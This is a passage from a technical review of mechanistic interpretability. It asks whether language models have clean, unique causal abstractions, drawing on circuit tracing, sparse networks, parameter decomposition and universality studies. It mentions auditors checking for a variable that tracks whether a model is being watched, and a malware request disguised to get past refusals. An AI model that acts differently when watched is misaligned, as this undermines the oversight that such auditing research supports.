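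*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) begins with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together promote "Austin". A direct path also runs from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a memorised association.

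The researchers then intervened on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital almost unchanged. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is close to an interchange intervention on a variable for the state, and it is good evidence that Haiku has such a variable. The test isn't very precise, because the researchers pushed features well beyond their normal range, and they usually tried the intervention at several layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

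### The prompts and computation that the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the published accounts cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

Some of the rest is in the error terms. With 30 million features, the transcoder for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 percent. The graph does not show where an error term comes from, so a path traced back to one stops there. In a sample graph for the 18-layer model, about 61 percent of the prompt's influence on the output travelled only through features. In the graph for a malware request disguised with misspellings and odd capitals, almost everything on the disguised words was error. Auditors would care about this prompt more than most, but the graph could not show how the model came to refuse it.

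Freezing attention also hides how the model chooses which tokens to attend to. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that this prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not how the model found that token. The method would also miss most of the indirect-object circuit, because that circuit mainly determines which name the final heads attend to.

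Ameisen and colleagues also changed features in the corrected copy, made matching changes in the original, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged more with each additional layer. A graph that is accurate about nearby steps may therefore still be wrong about a long chain of them.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their most consistent finding is the model's complexity, and that a faithful description seems to need an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". If that is right, most of Haiku's behaviour has no clean abstraction in terms of these features. But the choice of features may account for some of the complexity, and better variables might give a smaller graph. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of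 them. They found none, because the transcoder had split "say during" into many narrower features.

Later work has mostly extended the method to new cases. In 2026, Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, launched a version that also traces attention. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a model that handles images, though human experts still work out the final circuit. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) traces only what changed when further training turned a base model into a reasoning model, a smaller and perhaps more achievable goal. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces circuits in image generators. Its results carried over well to a close relative of the first model, but only partly to a different one. In that model, edits to an object's colour still destroyed a third of the objects.

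It is uncertain whether the replacement model works like the original. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* found real structure with the method, but also hints that the transcoder divides up the computation differently from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues give an example of how this can happen, using a prompt that asks which country Copenhagen is in. When each layer has a separate transcoder, the graph shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly strengthening each other. The cross-layer version combines many of these steps, so its graph is much easier to read. If the original model does go through all the steps, the simpler graph is wrong about the mechanism.

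### Which behaviours researchers choose

Researchers tend to study behaviours that are likely to have neat explanations. Wang and colleagues chose their task partly because an understandable algorithm could solve it. In their study of weight-sparse transformers, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, then picked three circuits to interpret by hand because those circuits looked simple. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples a biased sample.

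This is a sensible way to start a field, and it doesn't cast doubt on any particular circuit. But the number of published circuits is almost no evidence of what share of a model's behaviour has a clean abstraction. The estimate of a quarter is more useful because it counts failures. However, Lindsey and colleagues chose the prompts and judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, and insight into a prompt is much less than a faithful account of it. The failures may also be due to the tools rather than the model.

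A fairer estimate would require sampling behaviours at random from ordinary text, setting the standard for success in advance, and reporting every failure. This has been too laborious to do by hand. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a way for language models to label and group the features, which could make it practical. So far the method has covered only one model and 15 reference graphs, and it does not account for where in the prompt each feature is active. The paper suggests using it to search for interesting graphs, but annotating a random sample would be more informative, because searching would reintroduce selection bias.

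### Networks trained to have small circuits

Gao and colleagues train a network to be less tangled, rather than trying to untangle a dense one. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training goes on. A unit with only a few connections can't easily spread one concept over many other units.

To find the circuit for a task, they attach a switch to every node and use gradient descent to turn off as many as possible while keeping the loss low. They fix each switched-off node at its average value over all the training text. This is a stricter test than the one Wang and colleagues used, which averaged over similar sentences, because such an average still contains a lot of information about what kind of word should come next.

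The resulting circuits are far smaller than those in dense models, and the one for closing quotation marks is the cleanest. Its four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Counting brackets is a slightly harder task, but its circuit is much messier, even though the network was designed to be readable. The main components of that circuit have 283 connections, and less important components that Gao and colleagues left out of their account have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without already knowing the task.

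Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. In a model of fixed size, forcing more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the leading models.

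These circuits show that gradient descent can find clean solutions to some language tasks when the training procedure forces it to, but not that it finds them otherwise. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers have individually understandable roles, far more than in dense models. This suggests that the training procedure created much of the structure.

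Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of network with bridges, simple maps that translate a dense model's activations into a sparse model's and back. They trained the sparse model and the bridges together so that a computation could switch models partway through and still give good predictions. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second task, about whether a line of code should end in a colon.

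The bridge experiment shows that the dense model has a direction that controls the type of quotation mark. It doesn't show that the dense model computes or uses this information with the same small circuit, and the sparse model matches the dense one partly because the researchers trained it to. OpenAI suggests two ways forward: extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models and developing more efficient training methods. A sparse model that closely matched a dense one across a wide range of behaviour, including under interventions at every layer, would be much better evidence about the dense model.

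### Splitting up the weights of a dense network

Parameter decomposition starts from an ordinary network and leaves its weights as they are. It tries to write them as a sum of simple components, each of which matters only on some inputs. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, present the latest version, adversarial parameter decomposition. They write each weight matrix as

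W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term measures how far the incoming activations point along one direction, v, and writes the result along another direction, u. If the activations on some input are perpendicular to v, the term contributes nothing, so removing it has no effect on that input. The method can use more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can allow for superposition.

The method looks for terms that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input. It must also be safe to remove the unneeded terms in any combination. Suppose two terms cancel, one adding 5 to some activation and the other subtracting 5. A test that always removes them together would count both as unneeded, even though removing only one would ruin the output. Earlier versions of the method removed random combinations, which can miss the harmful ones. The new version searches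 for the combination whose removal does the most damage and trains the terms to reduce that damage.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found components with understandable roles and used them to trace circuits for closing brackets and for choosing between words like "his" and "her". They also rewrote by hand part of how the model predicts emotions, and got the result they expected. Many of the components in attention layers span several heads. If this is typical, whole heads were the wrong units for describing the indirect-object circuit, which might explain why that circuit has such unclear boundaries.

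*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) used a related method to recover mechanisms for the indirect-object task in Qwen-3-8B, a model more than a hundred times larger. The method ties each component to the features it reads or writes, because the weights alone can be decomposed in more than one way.

Of all these methods, parameter decomposition is the most informative about ordinary dense networks. Its components must add up to the network's actual weights and withstand a search for ways to break them, while a transcoder has neither constraint. But the method still favours a particular kind of answer. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input, and they note that this presupposes that real networks have such mechanisms. Searching for rarely needed components can't establish this by itself, because the search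 will return the best set it can find for any network. As with sparse autoencoders, a comparison with randomly weighted networks would help show how much of the structure comes from training.

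## Whether the abstraction is unique

More than one causal abstraction of a network may pass every test. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions together allow only one value for each parameter. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to interpretability, defining the explanation of a network's behaviour as identifiable if only one explanation meets a fixed standard of validity.

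Uniqueness can fail in several ways. One network may have several good abstractions. Two analysts may reach different conclusions about the same network, even if only one is right. Two networks trained separately on the same task may have different abstractions, even if each has only one.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to check huge numbers of candidate explanations. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. An explanation has to state which logic gates, such as AND and OR, the network uses to compute XOR, and which units hold the gates' values.

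Researchers usually look for such an explanation in one of two ways. Some find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts, as Wang and colleagues did for the indirect-object task. Others choose an algorithm and then search the network for its variables, as in distributed alignment search. Méloux and colleagues tried both. Starting from circuits, they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. These circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. Starting from algorithms, they tested only two of the 56 possible ones and found 159 ways to map them onto the network with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1, with at least one for each algorithm.

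Wider networks had even more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

The larger figures overstate the problem, because the circuit-first search doesn't swap activations between runs. Suppose a network computes XOR with two units, h1 = x + y and h2 = ReLU(x + y − 0.5), and the output 3h1 − 4h2, where anything above 0.5 counts as 1. We could interpret h1 as OR and h2 as AND, or h1 as AND and h2 as OR, if we change which activations of each unit count as 0 and which as 1. Both interpretations fit all four inputs, since XOR means "OR but not AND". But if an experimenter runs the network on (0, 1) and swaps in the value of h1 from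 (1, 1), which is 2, the output is 6 − 2 = 4, which counts as 1. The first interpretation predicts 1, while the second predicts 0.

The 159 mappings had already passed tests of this kind, so interventions rule out some explanations but still leave more than one. Some of the mappings may be duplicates. If the first layer computes OR and the second layer copies it, a mapping to either layer is correct. But the two algorithms do differ, since one checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, while the other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

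The implications for large models are unclear. Networks that Méloux and colleagues trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, at least up to four gates. Language models perform a vast number of tasks, which should reduce the number of explanations per task, but they are also far larger, which should increase it. A network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, which is bigger than the logic-gate networks, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

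Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for alternative circuits in three language models with one to two billion parameters. Each question took two steps, such as identifying the country that has the Eiffel Tower and then naming its capital. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 units and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step only. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer ("France" in this example) to the final one ("Paris"). Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no units in common could each change the answer.

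These subsets aren't necessarily rival mechanisms. The units' effects roughly added up, so the answer changed whenever enough of them pushed in the same direction. An abstraction with one variable for the total push would cover both subsets. This would also explain why alternatives were more common when the model was less confident, since a smaller push is then enough to change the answer. However, Yavuz chose the cut-off for confidence after seeing some of the results. The experiment is a good reason not to call any one small set of units "the" mechanism, but it doesn't show that the model has two abstractions.

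### Whether two analysts would agree

Even if a network has only one good abstraction, analysts may not converge on it. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested this with the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Mahale took options from published work for seven of the choices an analyst has to make, such as how to disable a connection, and ran 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared only 4 percent of their connections.

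Mahale then turned each circuit into a simple statement of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73 percent of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to many components in early layers, and the next most common to a few components in late layers. Part of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and asked only which layers mattered most, the statements still differed 27 percent of the time.

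Circuits of the same size agreed more often than random ones, so the circuits did contain some information. Miller and colleagues found that some of the analysts' choices also change which task the circuit is for. Analysts who first agreed on the exact task would probably disagree less, but the study covers only one model and one task, so it can't show how much less.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a similar problem, even when every setting is the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which determines their initial weights. They counted a latent as shared if it had a match in the other SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 42 percent of their latents for a layer of Pythia-160M and 30 percent for Llama 3 8B, where each SAE had 131,000 latents.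 Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret, so a plausible description of a latent doesn't show that another SAE would find it.

In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, larger SAEs agreed with each other less than smaller ones did, whereas they should agree more if SAEs were gradually uncovering a fixed list of features. Training for longer increased agreement, and an older SAE design was more consistent than the newer one they mainly used. A general latent in a small SAE can also become several more specific ones in a larger SAE, and Leask and colleagues concluded in 2025 that latents are not the basic units of a model.

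Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared. Most latents reappeared in nearly every SAE or in almost none, and the average rate was about 75 percent. Removing the stable latents harmed both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which were active less than half as often. The unstable latents tended to respond to superficial patterns, such as fragments of words.

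Unstable latents from different SAEs occupied similar subspaces, so they weren't pure noise either. Suppose a model's activations fill a plane evenly. One SAE could describe the plane with three directions 120 degrees apart, and another could use the same three directions turned by 60 degrees. The closest directions from the two SAEs would have a cosine of only 0.5, so none would count as shared, but both SAEs would describe the plane equally well. In GPT-2, however, the subspace that the unstable latents shared had an effective dimension of about 60 percent of the layer's, so knowing that a variable lies in that subspace doesn't help much in finding it.

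### Whether separate networks find the same abstraction

Olah and colleagues' third speculative claim was that similar features and circuits form in different networks, which researchers call universality. If this is true, interpreting one network would help with interpreting the next. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two hypotheses that support it. The first, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that networks' representations become more similar as the networks become larger and better at prediction, because the representations approach the real structure of the world that produced the data. Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models by checking whether both treat the same items as close neighbours. More capable language models agreed better with the vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1. Huh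 and colleagues left open whether this score reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement.

The second is the natural abstraction hypothesis of John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. It holds that the structure of the world makes certain summaries natural, such as the temperature of a gas, so very different minds and machines will learn roughly the same ones. Wentworth and David Lorell made part of this precise. Suppose some data come in two parts. A variable A mediates between them if, once A is known, one part gives no further information about the other. A variable B is redundant if either part alone determines it. If A mediates and B is redundant, then A must determine B. If B could still vary once A was known, the first part would reveal B and therefore something new about the second part, which contradicts the assumption about A.

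It follows that if two learners each use a variable that is both mediating and redundant, each variable determines the other, so they differ only in their labels. The bias of a coin comes close to meeting both conditions when the data are two long series of flips. Someone who knows the bias can't predict one series any better by seeing the other, and either series alone is enough to estimate the bias. But many useful concepts may not be redundant. The theorem is also about variables in the data, so it doesn't show that a network that predicts the data well uses those variables in its computation.

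Small networks give the clearest evidence against strong forms of universality. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues found that transformers can learn modular addition in at least two ways. One is the rotation algorithm that Nanda and colleagues described. The other also places the numbers a and b on a circle, but averages the two points instead of adding their angles. With w as the frequency, the midpoint is

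cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, and the network can get the answer from that line. The method works badly when the two numbers are almost opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. For addition modulo 113 at the lowest frequency, two numbers that differ by 56 give a signal only 1.4 percent as strong as two equal numbers. The network compensates by using several frequencies.

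The two algorithms give the same answers, but researchers can tell them apart because only the averaging method gives a weaker signal when the numbers are far apart. Small changes to the architecture or starting weights can determine which one a network learns, and some networks use both. Both algorithms place numbers on circles, so networks can have similar representations and still compute with them differently. Evidence for the Platonic representation hypothesis is therefore only weak evidence that networks share a causal abstraction.

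Researchers had a similar dispute about networks that learn group operations. The 120 ways to reorder five objects, for example, form a group. The network receives two reorderings and has to name the single one that has the same effect as doing both in turn. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded in 2023 that such networks represent each reordering as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Different networks used different sets of matrices, which they took as evidence for a weak form of universality. Stander and colleagues studied similar networks but found that units sort the reorderings into classes called cosets and combine the results. One coset, for example, contains all the reorderings that move the first object to the third place.

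In 2024, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed and described the networks in a way that partly unifies the two accounts. They tested their description by using it to prove that a network is accurate without checking every input. For 45 percent of the networks they trained on reordering five objects, they could prove an accuracy of at least 95 percent, while the earlier accounts gave no useful guarantee. At least part of the dispute therefore arose because the explanations were incomplete, not because the networks had several equally good ones. The result also suggests that analysts can converge if they have a demanding enough test.

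Earlier studies found that two sizes of the language model GPT-2 share one circuit for the indirect-object task, while Pythia models of all sizes share a different one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* compares the models without describing their algorithms. Its method makes variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect the task, then checks whether the variants of two models are as similar to each other as variants of the same model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. However, all the Pythia models learned from the same texts in the same order, so their agreement is weaker evidence of universality than agreement between unrelated models would be.

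### What the uniqueness theorems assume

Several papers from 2026 prove some form of uniqueness under certain conditions. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) assume that a network's representation is already divided into blocks of coordinates, and that each block determines one variable of an exact abstraction. They prove that rewriting the contents of each block in any reversible way, and then reordering the coordinates, preserves every abstraction of this kind, and that any other reversible change breaks at least one.

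A change of representation that mixes blocks can make a simple intervention on one variable depend on another, even when the change loses no information. Suppose x1 and x2 are separate variables with values 0 or 1, and a new representation stores y1 = x1 XOR x2 and y2 = x2. To set x1 to 0 in the new representation, an experimenter has to copy the current value of y2 into y1, because no fixed value of y1 gives x1 = 0 for both values of x2.

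Gerasimov and colleagues found one large region that thousands of latents share, rather than a small block for each variable of a language model. If each variable had its own block, SAEs could find different directions inside a block and still give the same abstraction. Real networks also rarely have exact abstractions. Zaghw and colleagues tested their idea only on small artificial examples. Five of their eleven networks reconstructed the data well enough to include, and edits designed for one of the five had nearly the intended effect in the other four.

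In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to find the variables without a human proposing them. They assume that units influence each other only through a small number of hidden factors, which serve as the variables of the abstraction. The key condition is that every factor has anchors, meaning at least one unit that influences only that factor and at least one unit influenced only by that factor. The pattern of connections between units then determines the factors uniquely, apart from their order. Without further assumptions, the factors' values are determined only up to a reversible relabelling.

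Trained networks probably don't meet these conditions in a useful way. In an ordinary dense network, every unit in one layer influences every unit in the next. Taken literally, the theorem would therefore give one factor for each pair of neighbouring layers, which is unique but explains nothing. A more informative result requires deciding which weak connections to ignore. If features are in superposition, many units will also take part in several features, so anchors may be rare. Saulus and colleagues' method also requires knowing the number of factors in advance.

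They tried it on five small networks that decide whether a number below one million is divisible by 6, and set it to find three factors. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. The match with divisibility by 3 was much weaker, at 0.32 on a measure that also detects nonlinear relationships. But irrelevant properties, such as divisibility by 7, scored at most 0.14. The networks may have used a different method than people would expect, or the search may have missed the right variable. The theorem can't settle this, because it applies only if its assumptions hold.

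*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* also proves limits on how much the abstractions of two networks can differ when their representations are similar. Its method distinguished well between six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and gave higher scores to pairs of sorting algorithms than to a sorting algorithm paired with a counting one. But the guarantee is weaker for shorter abstractions, because many different networks can implement the same short algorithm. It also requires that a linear map can approximately recover each layer's representation from the network's output. This seems unlikely to hold for the early layers of a language model, which usually contain a lot of information that never reaches the output.

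### How much uniqueness is needed

One reply to these results is that uniqueness up to an equivalence class is enough. Two abstractions that differ only in their labels or in the coordinates inside a block are the same for every practical purpose, like the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. This resolves many apparent conflicts between SAEs, but not the one between the two accounts of x² − y². One account uses the variables s = x + y and d = x − y, which each mix the two variables of the other. To set x to a fixed value without changing y, an experimenter has to change both s and d by amounts that depend on the current state. The two accounts are therefore not equivalent by Zaghw and colleagues' standard, even though each can be calculated from the other.

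Another reply is that several descriptions can be true at once. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) accepts that SAE features are not the only way to divide up a model's activity, but notes that different approaches describe the same computation at different scales and in different forms. This reply works well for the modular addition networks, where a more abstract account covers circuits that differ in detail. It doesn't answer Méloux and colleagues, who compared explanations with the same purpose and level of detail. They suggest that such conflicts may be tolerable if each explanation is good enough for prediction and control. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make identical predictions.

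That is reasonable if the aim is to predict or change a network's output. It helps less if an auditor wants to know whether a model has a variable that represents whether it is being watched. The auditor could instead ask what happens under a particular intervention, because explanations that make the same predictions will agree on the answer.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that each network has one idealised explanation. They defend this view by adapting an argument from the philosophy of science, that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories weren't at least roughly true. They argue that neural networks also predict new cases very well, so their representations probably correspond to real things. They then apply the same argument to a researcher's explanation of a network. If the explanation successfully predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations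 meet Harding's criteria for representation, it would be a miracle if the explanation were far from the network's own.

The argument gives some reason to believe that a well-tested explanation is close to the truth, but it doesn't establish that it is the only one. The success of either account of x² − y² is no miracle, because each describes the layer correctly. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always settle the choice either. It didn't in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, and they doubt that anyone should reject a completely different explanation just because it has one extra unit.

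### What non-uniqueness implies for existence

A network with several clean abstractions has at least one, so non-uniqueness is no argument against existence. But it can weaken the evidence for existence, because if thousands of conflicting explanations pass a test, passing it is a poor reason to believe any of them. Méloux and colleagues' XOR network may well have a clean abstraction, but the fact that one of 45,000 interpretations fits its activations doesn't show that it does.

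We can distinguish rival accounts by experiment only if they predict different results for some intervention. The two accounts of x² − y² always predict the same results, but the two interpretations of the units in the XOR example predicted different results for a swap that nobody had yet tried, and a single experiment eliminated one. Many of the rival explanations in the literature can probably be distinguished this way, as in the XOR example, because researchers test only a small share of the possible interventions.

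Disagreement between analysts is harder to interpret. Mahale's circuits could differ because GPT-2 small has several good abstractions, because it has one that the software usually misses, or because it has none and each setting picks out a different part of an intertwined mechanism. Repeating the experiment on a transformer compiled from a known program would be a useful check. If the same settings produced circuits that differed just as much, the software would be the cause. If the circuits matched, the differences in GPT-2 small would be some evidence that its mechanism has no clean boundary.

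## Whether a network could work without a short explanation

A network could perform well even if no description much shorter than the network predicts its behaviour. Let N be the length of the network's weights in bits, after rounding them as far as its performance allows. A description is a program that takes an input and any intervention on the network, and predicts the resulting output. Its length includes the alignment map. The network has no short explanation if every description shorter than some fraction of N, such as a hundredth, makes more errors than we are willing to accept on the inputs we care about. Whether a network has a short explanation can therefore depend on the fraction, error tolerance and inputs we choose. Even a network that does a very simple task could need a long description, because the description must also predict the effects of interventions.

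Most long files have no much shorter description, because there are far fewer short files than long ones. Fewer than one file in 2⁹⁹ can be shortened by 100 bits. If training picked weights at random, a network would almost certainly have no much shorter exact description. But training doesn't pick weights at random, and an abstraction only has to be roughly right. So this argument shows that the idea of a network with no short explanation is coherent, but not that such a network is likely. Nobody can settle the question by trying every short program, because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of just 1,000 bits.

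### Machines trained by random mutation

The network that memorises random telephone numbers has no short explanation because its task has none. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software designer, thinks that trained systems usually lack a short explanation even when the task is simple. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), he replaced neural networks with systems simple enough that one can draw every step they take.

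One of these is a grid of black and white cells. Each cell's colour depends on the three nearest cells in the row above and on which of two rules applies at that place. Rule A turns a cell black only if the middle one of the three is black and the outer two are white. Rule B turns it black if one outer cell is black and the other two cells are white, or if all three are black. The choice of rule at each place acts as a weight. To train the grid, Wolfram's program switches the rule at a random place and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse.

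One goal was a pattern that starts from a single black cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps. A simple solution is to use rule A everywhere except at one place. Rule A repeats the black cell in every row, and using rule B in that cell's column at the right row ends the pattern, because rule B turns a cell white when only the middle cell above it is black. Instead, random mutation normally finds grids whose complicated patterns happen to last for 50 steps. Grids trained with 50,000 mutations to compute a simple function with a few jumps also worked, but Wolfram could see no identifiable mechanism in them.

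Wolfram's explanation is computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if no method of predicting what it will do is much quicker than running it. Wolfram holds that even very simple programs are often irreducible, and that training finds pieces of such behaviour that happen to suit the goal. He compares this to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's pattern is which stones were available. On this view, we can trace every step of a trained network but shouldn't expect a general account of why it works. Wolfram also thinks that making networks understandable would take away much of their power.

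However, irreducibility concerns how long a prediction takes, not how long an explanation is. Eight bits specify any rule of the kind Wolfram uses, one for each arrangement of three cells. Some of these rules, when applied everywhere, produce patterns that seem to have no shortcut for predicting them. Such a system has a very short explanation, but it saves no time. Wolfram's trained grids are harder to explain because each place has its own rule, so a full description takes one bit per place. The evidence for his view is therefore the irregular arrangement of the rules rather than irreducibility.

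That evidence consists mostly of pictures of single cells, and a system can look disorderly in one set of variables and orderly in another. The units of the network that adds modulo 113 also look irregular until someone analyses them as sines and cosines. Wolfram's training also did little to make the grids orderly. It didn't penalise complexity, and it left nothing to generalise to. The 50-step goal involved a single starting pattern, and the training examples for the function covered every position of the single black cell that served as the input. In this respect the grids are like the network that Kumar and colleagues trained to draw a skull, and the argument from generalisation hardly applies to either.

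Wolfram expects every irreducible system to contain pockets of reducibility. In a gas, for example, nobody can follow all the molecules, but the pressure and temperature obey simple laws. He expects such regularities to be more obvious in larger systems, but doubts whether they will reveal how a network processes information. The variable for the US state that Lindsey and colleagues changed in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a regularity that does reveal this. So Wolfram's models don't show that large networks lack clean abstractions, only that a training process can miss a simple mechanism and find a complicated one that works just as well.

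### The argument from complex systems

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott think neural networks are too large and complex to explain through their smallest parts. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they describe AI models as complex systems, with huge numbers of parts joined by many weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists likewise don't forecast the weather by tracking molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of nerve cells.

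They also point out that the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, engineers could probably build a model orders of magnitude smaller, and nobody would have needed the large one.

This is a good argument against a one-paragraph explanation, but a clean abstraction doesn't have to be that short. A one-terabyte model is a billion times as long as a one-kilobyte paragraph. A one-gigabyte explanation would be a thousandth of the model's length and would still fill well over a thousand books. Nobody could remember all of it, but engineers understand large operating systems without remembering all the code. They divide the system into parts and read the parts they need, which is why modularity matters as much as length.

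Part of a model's size comes from the facts it stores. A program might answer questions about capital cities by looking them up in a list of a million places. The list can't be much shorter, but the mechanism takes one sentence to explain. A language model might similarly combine fairly short mechanisms with a very large store of facts. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument would then limit how far anyone could shrink the whole model, but not how briefly someone could explain what it does with its facts. It's unclear how neatly real models separate their mechanisms from their facts.

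Their point about rare cases is harder to answer. They argue that much of a model's complexity deals with situations in which no simple rule gives the right answer. Shortening an explanation removes these exceptions first, and they are often the dangerous cases. If a model receives a billion requests a day, an abstraction that predicts its behaviour correctly on 99.9 percent of them is wrong about a million.

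Hendrycks and Hiscott accept higher-level descriptions. They recommend representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many units that correspond to properties such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken those patterns. Like causal abstraction, this requires variables whose changes have predictable effects. In weather, pressure and temperature are such variables, and they summarise vast numbers of molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott are therefore objecting to building explanations up from small parts and to expecting complete ones, but a causal abstraction can start at a higher level and cover only some of the model's behaviour.

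They also point to the field's record. In one study, saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a network's decision, barely changed when researchers randomised some of the network's layers. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the units involved in a single task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and those units did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. This record is a good reason to distrust the methods. It may also be a reason to think there was no short explanation to find, but that depends on how well the methods find one when it exists.

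### Failing to find a structure that exists

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested methods from neuroscience on a system with a known structure. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early video games, and treated games such as Donkey Kong and Space Invaders as its behaviour. Jonas told Science News, for *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, that people understand this chip at every level, which is not true of anything in biology. They know how its transistors form logic gates, how the gates form larger units such as adders, and how those units carry out a program.

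Jonas and Kording disabled transistors, measured what each transistor responded to, analysed patterns in the chip's activity and reduced that activity to a few dimensions. Although they could perform any experiment and record everything, they concluded that many of these methods, used naively, do not lead to a meaningful understanding of the chip.

Disabling transistors could mislead an experimenter. If Donkey Kong uses some operation that Space Invaders doesn't, damage to that operation will stop only Donkey Kong. The experimenter might then call the damaged part a Donkey Kong transistor, even though the chip has no part for Donkey Kong. The experimenter would have found a real causal effect but described it with the wrong variable, the game rather than the operation.

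A search for a clean abstraction can fail because none exists or because the methods missed it. In Jonas and Kording's study of a chip, the methods missed an excellent abstraction. A failed search is therefore only as informative as the methods are reliable. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a network has a clean abstraction, and our methods would miss an existing one 90 percent of the time. After a failed search, the probability that one exists falls only to 47 percent. If the methods would miss it just 10 percent of the time, the probability falls to 9 percent. Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on artificial systems whose structure is known, as researchers do when they test theirs on compiled transformers or artificial features.

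The study doesn't support the opposite conclusion, that networks have hidden structure like the chip's. Engineers designed the 6502 in layers so that they could understand it. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether the brain has such a hierarchy. The same is true of trained networks.

### A conjecture about coincidences

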